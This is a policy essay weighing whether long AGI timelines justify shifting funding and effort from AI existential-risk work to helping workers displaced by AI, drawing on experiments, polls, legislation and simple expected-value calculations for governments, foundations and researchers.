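Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Axios in November that the focus on existential risk was "stealing all the attention" (Mills, *Wharton's Mollick*, 2026). He agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse, but he also worries about many things he thinks are certain to happen, including effects on jobs. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them. His argument is based on the certainty of these effects, and he doesn't claim that AGI is far off.

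In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (September 2026), Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti, similarly worries that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss "real risks" such as economic destabilization. This argument also depends on people being certain that the warnings are true.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, argues mainly from justice. It objects to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people. It argues that this calculation makes any harm to people alive today look trivial, and leaves no way to treat a violation of someone's rights as wrong regardless of the benefits elsewhere. It concludes that longtermist reasoning is bound to override present concerns. It also objects that forecasts of AGI are too uncertain, because they are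 personal judgments rather than observed frequencies.

Their objection works against people who decide everything by counting future lives, but not against Shulman and Thornley, who base their case for preventing catastrophes mostly on the interests of people already alive.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial made an earlier version of the complaint, telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The passages quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) mostly contrast speculation with "actual risks", though "tomorrow" also hints at distance. The editors also thought that fear of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

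*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of existential risk caused investment in AI. ChatGPT could have caused both by attracting investors and alarming researchers. The paper acknowledges that executives could distract from current harms by opposing regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

None of these critics' arguments depends on AGI being decades away, so they offer little support to someone who puts jobs first for that reason. The critics also don't all want the attention to go to jobs. AlgorithmWatch's work covers discrimination, election misinformation, data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI, so foundations that followed its advice might not fund any help for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

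### The Zurich experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less worried about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 and recruited different people for each: 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

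Hoes and Gilardi assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in writing style.

In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants whether AI was likely or able to cause various harms. They realised that this mixed up two questions, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three measures.

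This is how reading about existential risk changed the ratings:

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 | Yes, both times |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 | Only in the first |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 | No |
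| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 effects were zero, three or four would still look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance.

One result suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment found no fall. Averaged across the two experiments, the fall is less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real. In the first experiment, the warnings also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

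People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Job loss was among their most pressing concerns, along with bias and misinformation.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading a scary headline makes people worry less about other dangers. It is much weaker evidence about budgets or laws, because a survey respondent can rate two dangers as very serious, while a minister with limited time has to choose between them. Participants also read five headlines once, in 2024, which is very different from hearing months of warnings from the people who build AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

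Warnings about extinction could also reduce newspaper coverage of job loss. In September the columnist Lance Ulanoff wrote that the idea of AI ending humanity had "monopolized public discourse", according to TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity*. But the number of articles about jobs can rise even as their share of AI coverage falls. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a month about AI, 40 of them about jobs. If warnings about extinction double the total to 200 and the share about jobs falls to a quarter, the newspaper runs 50 articles about jobs. Showing that coverage of jobs shrank would require counting the articles about jobs before and after the warnings.

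### Price's case for working on both

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to the *Nature* editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Any sensible regulation of AI has to deal with both. He also quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's point that decisions made now may heavily constrain later ones.

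For example, a government might decide this year whether AI developers have to report what their models can do and which industries use them. Labour officials could use the reports to predict layoffs, and safety officials could use them to spot dangerous abilities. If the government lets companies keep this information secret, both groups may find it harder to change the rules once the companies are richer.

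Price's second argument, which he calls "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Anyone who wants to set existential risk aside therefore needs very strong evidence that it is tiny, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors had no such evidence.

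Price is right that the editorial dismissed the danger too easily. But a risk can deserve serious attention without deserving most of the budget, and a funder couldn't use his principle to decide how to divide $10 million. He accepts that money and time are limited, but thinks this favours addressing both problems together, since that avoids inefficient specialisation. This is convincing for regulators, who can often use one law for both problems, but less so for researchers, who usually have to specialise to do good work.

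### Which resources can move

| Resource | Could it move to the other problem? |
|---|---|
| Payroll taxes for unemployment benefits | Hardly at all |
| Staff of labour ministries and job centres | Very little |
| Staff of AI safety institutes | Partly |
| Experienced researchers | A few of them |
| Students choosing a career | Yes, over several years |
| Foundation grants | Yes, unless the donor has restricted them |
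| Legislators' and ministers' time | Yes, within days |
| Space in the news | Yes, within hours |

The largest sums are the hardest to move from one problem to the other. Federal law reserves the payroll taxes that fund American unemployment benefits almost entirely for that purpose. A president couldn't add to these funds by closing an AI safety institute.

The staff of such an institute could shift some of their work to job loss. People who measure whether a model can break into a network could also measure which office tasks it can finish, and labour officials would find that useful. They would be much less help in designing wage insurance. Similarly, a researcher who has spent ten years studying neural networks can't quickly become a labour economist. Economists who model automation can switch more easily. Jones, for instance, applied his usual methods to existential risk.

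Students can still choose either field. If AGI is three years off, hardly anyone who starts a degree now will finish training in time to help, so the two fields compete mostly for people already working in them. If it is thirty years off, they compete for a whole generation of graduates. The fifth premise is therefore more plausible on a long timeline, at least when the resource in question is people.

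AlgorithmWatch's argument is most persuasive for foundations, which can choose freely what to fund. Müller and Spielkamp complain that longtermists receive outsized resources, and cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had directed to AI safety. But that would cover only about two days of normal US spending on job programmes and unemployment benefits. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, so money it took away from AI safety might well go to fighting malaria instead of retraining workers.

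Competition for money would affect the two fields very differently because their funding is so unequal. Moving 1 percent of that American public spending on displaced workers to AI safety would add the equivalent of about a third of this year's philanthropic funding for AI safety. Moving all of that philanthropic funding to displaced workers would add only about 3 percent to public spending on them. But a small foundation that pays for trials of new job policies could lose a large part of its income if its donors switched to AI safety.

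Political attention is limited and easy to redirect. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. That is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that job loss got less attention as a result. The senators held nine forums in 2023, including one on the workforce and one on catastrophic risks.

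A clearer example comes from November 2026, after Meta's head of AI warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded that Congress's "top priority" had to be reining in the leading AI companies. Congress can have only one top priority, but Ansari also wanted to pause the development of advanced AI, which would probably protect some jobs as well.

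### What Americans fear more

Before September 2026, Americans seem to have worried more about the economy than about losing control of AI. In July, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reported that voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked which worried them more, though it gave no figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) found that 58 percent of adults surveyed in June and July expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs over the next ten years.

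Far fewer expected to be affected themselves. In the centre's previous survey, in February and March, 29 percent were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI, which is about two in five of those who were working. People seem to worry more about society than about themselves. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in a national survey of fears from the spring, AI harming politics ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, while AI replacing people at work only made the top 25.

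In early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a backlash against AI that until then had mostly been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that within about a week of the resignation, 37 percent of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so, and another 26 percent saw a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by the end of the month, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

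Concern about jobs was still very high in October, though it should have fallen that autumn if fear of extinction crowded it out. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Majorities of both parties agreed on both aims. Concern about jobs may still have dropped slightly, since pollsters didn't ask the same question before September, and the answers don't show which aim people would choose if they could have only one.

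The two worries also tend to go together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about its other effects. One worry could increase the other, or some people may just distrust AI in general.

There is also little sign that talk of extinction has weakened support for regulation, which *Nature*'s editors feared it would do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

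Safety campaigners may even gain by talking about jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearby harms such as lost work. The researchers argue that warnings about extinction had not kept people mobilised, though they wrote before the alarm of September 2026. But voters who join safety campaigners over jobs may be satisfied with a law that protects jobs and does nothing about dangerous models.

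### Unions, safety groups and the same bills

Labour and safety groups have sometimes backed the same bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Economic Security California, an anti-poverty group that campaigns for cash support, co-sponsored it. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, whose members had gone on strike partly over AI the year before, urged the governor to sign the bill, but he vetoed it. The alliance shows that a union can support work on catastrophic risk. But safety groups didn't have to give up anything for that support, so the alliance doesn't show how either side would behave if they had to bargain.

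Senator Bernie Sanders has taken up both job loss and existential risk. In October 2025 his staff published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. In September 2026, The Blaze reports, he proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Some critics of the industry think he has been misled. When Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk, the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 described it as the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism".

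Bargaining over a bill can still set the two causes against each other. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal bill from June 2026 that would create strong protections against catastrophic risks but, in exchange, block state laws on AI model development for three years. Critics fear that it could override some child safety laws without adequate replacements. States could still regulate how people use AI, so a state law on replacing workers with AI would probably survive. If a later compromise blocked those laws too, unions would have good reason to oppose it, even if they wanted the safety rules.

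## When would a long timeline justify moving resources to job loss?

A long timeline justifies moving resources from existential risk to job loss if AGI is very unlikely to come soon, safety work can wait, and help for workers is needed and effective. Even then, a later date usually makes safety work only a few times less valuable, so it changes the decision only for people who already thought spending on either problem would do almost equal good.

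### Five conditions

For the date of AGI to be the reason for the move, all of these have to be true:

1. AGI has only a small chance of arriving in the next few years.
2. AI that falls short of AGI causes serious job loss.
3. Extra effort reduces the harm from that job loss.
4. Safety work loses little by waiting.
5. The same resources can serve either problem.

Safety work keeps most of its value if AGI could come soon, or if people have to start preparing now even for a late arrival. There is no reason to move money to job loss if weaker AI does little damage to workers, or if nobody knows how to repair the damage. Someone might still put jobs first in any of these cases, perhaps because they think safety research is useless, but the date of AGI would not be their reason.

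A late median date for AGI doesn't mean the chance of early AGI is small. Two people can both give 2045 as their median while one puts the chance of AGI within five years at 20 percent and the other puts it at 2 percent. Only the second can safely treat existential risk as a later problem.

Weaker AI has already reduced hiring of young people, but it may not cause mass unemployment. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like* presents three scenarios for the American economy in 2030, based on a model that Korinek and Jones helped build. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, yet unemployment stays within its historical range and knowledge workers' pay is roughly flat. Unemployment exceeds the level of a typical recession only in the extreme scenario, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself. The economists think that scenario would probably require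 AI that improves itself.

This is a problem for the jobs-first argument, because self-improving AI is also what many safety researchers fear most. Someone who expects AGI to be decades away should expect one of the milder scenarios, at least until 2030. However, the model doesn't track individual workers or include very capable robots. A mild scenario that lasted twenty years could also still displace millions of people.

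Extra effort can reduce the harm, but how much depends on the policy. Cash reliably helps people who have lost their pay, while retraining results vary. Even wage insurance, which did well in the United States, has a weaker record in Canada and Germany, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its June policy framework.

Some safety research can wait, but recruiting people and building organisations can't. Advocates of putting jobs first rarely ask which work on job loss could also wait. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said very fast growth could bring a tax windfall large enough to pay for help that is "unimaginable today". If he is right, some help for displaced workers would be easier to fund later. But some economists doubt that growth will be that fast, and a windfall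 wouldn't fix old benefit computer systems in time. Since both problems include work that can wait and work that can't, it makes little sense to compare urgent help for workers with the least urgent safety research.

Resources that can serve either problem include foundation grants, ministers' time and students' careers, but not the payroll taxes that fund unemployment benefits.

### How much difference the date makes

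Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AGI comes soon, by which time people will have put 5 units of effort into safety. Otherwise it comes later, after 50 units. If each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of one more unit is the probability of each case divided by the total effort in it:

0.2 ÷ 5 + 0.8 ÷ 50 = 0.04 + 0.016 = 0.056

Most of that value comes from the early case, even though it is four times less likely. Now cut the chance of an early AGI to 2 percent:

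0.02 ÷ 5 + 0.98 ÷ 50 = 0.004 + 0.0196 ≈ 0.024

Safety work is now worth about 2.4 times less. Whether this changes the decision depends on what a unit of work on job loss is worth on the same scale. If it is worth 0.04, safety is the better choice at 20 percent and job loss at 2 percent. If it is worth 0.01, safety is better at both percentages, and if it is worth 0.1, job loss is better at both. The date changes the choice only if the two problems were already within a factor of about 2.4 of each other.

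Delaying only the late case makes much less difference. Suppose the chance of early AGI stays at 20 percent, but late AGI comes decades later than before, after 100 units of effort. One more unit of effort is then worth 0.048, only a seventh less than before.

The 2.4 depends heavily on how much work other people will do before a late AGI:

| Total effort before a late AGI | Value at 20% early | Value at 2% early | Times less valuable |
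|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.120 | 0.102 | 1.2 |
| 50 units | 0.056 | 0.024 | 2.4 |
| 200 units | 0.044 | 0.009 | 4.9 |
| 500 units | 0.042 | 0.006 | 7.0 |

If later generations will work hard on safety, today's safety work matters mainly in case AGI comes early, so a lower chance of early AGI removes most of that work's value. A large increase in safety funding is plausible. In a scenario by Chuzeville, the money available each year for AI safety, narrowly defined, rises 31-fold between 2025 and 2028, although at first the field can make good use of only about four times the 2025 amount.

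Discounting also makes the date matter more. If a late AGI is forty years away and people discount that case by 3 percent a year, the factor rises from 2.4 to about 4.5. But if today's work attracts more work, as recruiting does, the date may hardly matter. If both cases are equally dangerous, the factor can't exceed ten with these early and late efforts, because the chance of an early AGI has fallen only tenfold.

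Two percent is also only a tenth of the chance that Ord gives transformative AI of arriving within five years.

### Both problems in dollars

A 1 percent risk of extinction equals an expected loss of 3.4 million American lives, out of a population of about 340 million. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

Displacement does much less harm per person. Davis and von Wachter's estimates of lost pay, with an allowance for early deaths, put the harm to a million displaced workers at between $84 billion and about $540 billion. Even at the higher figure, AI would have to displace about 63 million Americans, roughly two in five workers, to do $34 trillion of harm.

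The gap narrows if the catastrophe is far off. Discounted over forty years, the $34 trillion shrinks to about $10 trillion at 3 percent a year and $2.3 trillion at 7 percent. At the higher rate, displacing between 4 million and 27 million workers today would do as much harm. This is the strongest argument for moving resources to job loss by this measure, but it requires a high discount rate and leaves out later generations and everyone outside the United States.

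Where the next dollar should go depends on how much risk it would remove as well as on scale, because spending can't remove the whole risk. Suppose a government spends $400 billion on AI safety. If this lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, as Shulman and Thornley hope their wider package against catastrophes would, each dollar yields $8.50 of benefit before discounting. If it lowers the risk by 0.005 points, as in Jones's baseline, each dollar yields 43 cents. The two assumptions differ by a factor of twenty, far more than the factor of 2.4 from changing the date.

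A small job-loss project could do better than either. A hypothetical $5 million trial of wage insurance for office workers might have a 1 percent chance of leading to a policy that spares a million people a tenth of their combined $84 billion loss. If the policy pays for itself, as the American scheme did, the expected benefit is $84 million, or about $17 per dollar spent on the trial.

But a dollar spent on a good safety grant could also do much more than the average dollar of a $400 billion programme. Safety work would match the trial if each billion dollars lowered the risk of extinction by 0.0005 percentage points. No one can measure a change that small, so a funder has to judge whether a particular project is likely to work.

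### What a government should do

Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. A government that applied the same test to job loss wouldn't have to rank the two problems. If a wage insurance scheme is worth its cost and a safety programme is worth twice its cost, the government should fund both.

The date still affects which programmes are worth funding. Suppose a safety programme is worth twice its cost if the danger is ten years away. If the danger is 25 years away instead, the programme is worth about 1.3 times its cost at a discount rate of 3 percent, but only 0.7 times at 7 percent. At the higher rate the government should drop it, but that would be no reason to give the money to displaced workers rather than, say, hospitals.

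Governments can also decide when to help workers without forecasting AGI at all. Anthropic proposes tying policy mainly to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, and perhaps new taxes on capital or AI use |

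At around 10 percent, Anthropic would also support rules to manage how quickly companies displace workers. The investment accounts come first because they need years to grow, and waiting for mass layoffs would be too late. The company also suggests watching pay and the size of the labour force. It has a commercial interest in how governments respond to AI, but triggers like these would be useful whoever proposed them.

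There is no such gauge for existential risk. In his Forethought essay, Ord warns ministers against two mistakes. The first is picking whichever timeline they like, as long as some experts find it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is waiting until experts agree, by which time only hasty and blunt measures may be left.

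### What a foundation should do

Foundations can move their money freely, so the date could matter more to them. They should look at particular programmes rather than whole problems. The National Skills Coalition lists about $1.1 billion of federal money for training and employing displaced workers in fiscal 2024. That is less than this year's expected philanthropic funding for AI safety, so an extra $10 million would be a larger percentage increase for the training programme. However, the same workers also benefit from much larger public programmes and from unemployment benefits.

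The OpenAI Foundation could face this choice. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists both economic impact and "AI resilience" among the foundation's areas, and the second includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. A foundation large enough to be the main funder of work on both problems shouldn't move everything from one to the other when its forecast changes. Suppose each doubling of its spending on a problem buys the same improvement, and it values a doubling for safety four times as highly as a doubling for job loss. It should then give safety 80 percent of the money. If a longer timeline cuts the value of safety work by a factor of 2.4, safety's share falls to about 63 percent.

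A small donor can hardly change the total spent on either problem, so they should usually give everything to whichever looks better. The same change in the forecast might redirect all of their donation or none of it.

If AGI is far off, money that leaves AI safety won't necessarily go to displaced workers, because other neglected problems compete for it. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, wants the movement to take on many more problems connected with AGI, such as AI-assisted coups and the welfare of AI systems. He includes gradual disempowerment but doesn't list ordinary job loss.

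MacAskill also gives a reason to revisit the question later. Investment in AI can't keep growing at its present pace, so he expects the chance of better-than-human AI arriving in any given year to drop a lot if it hasn't arrived within ten years. A foundation that still had money in 2036 might then have good grounds, which it lacks now, for believing that the early chance was small.

A modest change in the forecast needn't change an organisation's plans. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) that it would concentrate on AGI, which it thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. It now considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than the years before 2030, but has kept the strategy. That seems reasonable, since the new forecast still leaves a substantial chance that AGI arrives early. The charity says that its focus on AGI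 also leaves other problems more neglected.

### What a researcher should do

For a researcher, skills will often matter more than the date. If a labour economist would do five times as much good in her own field as in AI safety, she shouldn't switch when an earlier AGI forecast makes safety work only 2.4 times more valuable. Likewise, an experienced AI safety researcher shouldn't take up labour economics just because AGI looks further away.

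Students can more easily choose either problem, but their plans depend on when their work would matter. The newsletter Multiplier considers someone deciding whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy before starting work on AI. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make the student 40 percent more effective from then until the end of 2036. If 15 percent of the important decisions about AI come before 2029 and 45 percent come from 2029 through 2036, skipping the degree scores 15 + 45 = 60, while taking it scores 45 × 1.4 = 63.

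The degree wins narrowly, but only if the student's work would matter equally at all times. If work before 2029 achieves three times as much as later work, because few other people are doing it, skipping the degree scores 90 and taking it still scores 63. The factor of three may be completely wrong, according to the newsletter, but any factor above 1.2 is enough to favor skipping the degree.

The same calculation applies to a student who is thinking of becoming a labour economist. A student who can't contribute to AI safety before 2029 loses nothing by spending those years studying, so they have more reason to consider a field that takes longer to train for.

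People who agree about the date can therefore rightly choose different work. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies should focus on scenarios where AGI arrives very early, and school pupils on scenarios where it arrives later, even if both groups have the same forecast. A government could likewise expand unemployment insurance while a foundation pays for safety research.

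### When a very short timeline might favour jobs

A very short timeline might also be a reason to put job loss first. If AGI is a year away, a student who begins training in AI safety today will finish too late, while a cheque to a laid-off worker does some good within weeks.

A short timeline is a reason to move resources to job loss only for someone whose safety work would be slow and whose help for workers would be quick. Experienced safety researchers can start immediately. Retraining courses, tax reform and investment accounts take years, so a short timeline counts against them as much as it does against slow safety work. Employers also adopt AI gradually, so most of the people it will eventually displace might still have their jobs when AGI arrives.

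The argument also holds only if AGI is almost certain to arrive soon. On Ord's forecast, a three-year safety project has about a 10 percent chance of being too late, so it keeps about 90 percent of its expected value. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, it might lose half or more. It would lose nine tenths only if AGI had a 90 percent chance of arriving before the project finished.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests that even unfinished research may be useful, because AI systems, alone or with human researchers, could take over half-developed ideas. Without those ideas, people would have to rely more on AI's own judgment about what to study. This assumes that the AI is trustworthy enough to do safety research, which is a large assumption if AGI arrives quickly.

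Helping displaced workers could well be the best option for a donor who can give cash now and knows of no safety project that could use the money in time. New money for safety may therefore do the most good if AGI is neither imminent nor very far away, which fits Forethought's estimate that funders have the most leverage if AI research is fully automated by about 2035.

### Hedging and slow projects

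Ord recommends hedging by preparing for an early AGI somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready if AGI came early. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may make the opposite mistake and plan as if AGI will come early, instead of just preparing for the possibility.

Ord therefore wants the field as a whole to include slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence, including writing and publication. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80 percent of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. The other half of the time, a faster project is better, partly because direct work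 on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later.

His examples are encouraging but selective. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who pledge part of their income to charity. Ten years ago hardly anyone had heard of AI governance, and now the field has hundreds of practitioners. But many other organisations and fields from those years presumably came to little, and the calculation should include them too.

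Slow projects should also suit a world that may have changed. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be double-digit unemployment, different leading AI companies and a very different public mood. A safety plan built around today's politicians might be useless by then, but a government might want a well-tested design for income support. That is a good reason to include some job-loss policy in a portfolio meant for a late AGI, especially policy that takes years to test.

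If it is unclear which AGI date to prepare for, starting with the early one has an advantage. Delaney argues that people can move from urgent work to slower plans if AGI fails to arrive, but can't recover lost years if it arrives early. Forethought's researchers add that urgent work trains people who can then turn to other problems. But some people need to start now on a movement that takes twenty years to build, so not everyone can begin with the urgent work.

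### Are better forecasts worth the effort?

*Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, by a policy researcher then at OpenAI, argues that more precise forecasts would seldom change what people should do. In the researcher's view, developers should assess risks more rigorously, governments should start regulating AI seriously, and competent people should take jobs with both, whether AGI is ten or thirty years away. Only a difference as extreme as one year versus a hundred would call for very different plans. The researcher and some colleagues had correctly expected big improvements in language and image models between 2020 and 2022, but found that knowing this in advance didn't help them prepare very much.

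Replies to the essay pointed out some exceptions. If a very expensive measure is useful only when AGI comes within ten years, doubling the chance of that doubles the measure's value. A technology that needs thirty years to have an effect loses more than half its value if the median date is twenty years away. One commenter would scale up existing safety methods if AGI were five years off, look for new concepts if it were ten, and build up the field if it were twenty, but saw little difference between twenty and twenty-five years.

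The chance of AGI in the next few years matters to the choice between job loss and existential risk because it can change the value of safety work several times over. Better evidence that this chance is 2 percent rather than 20 would therefore be useful. But arguing over whether the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050 is much less useful to a funder than finding out how much a given amount of safety spending lowers the risk, or which policies help displaced workers.
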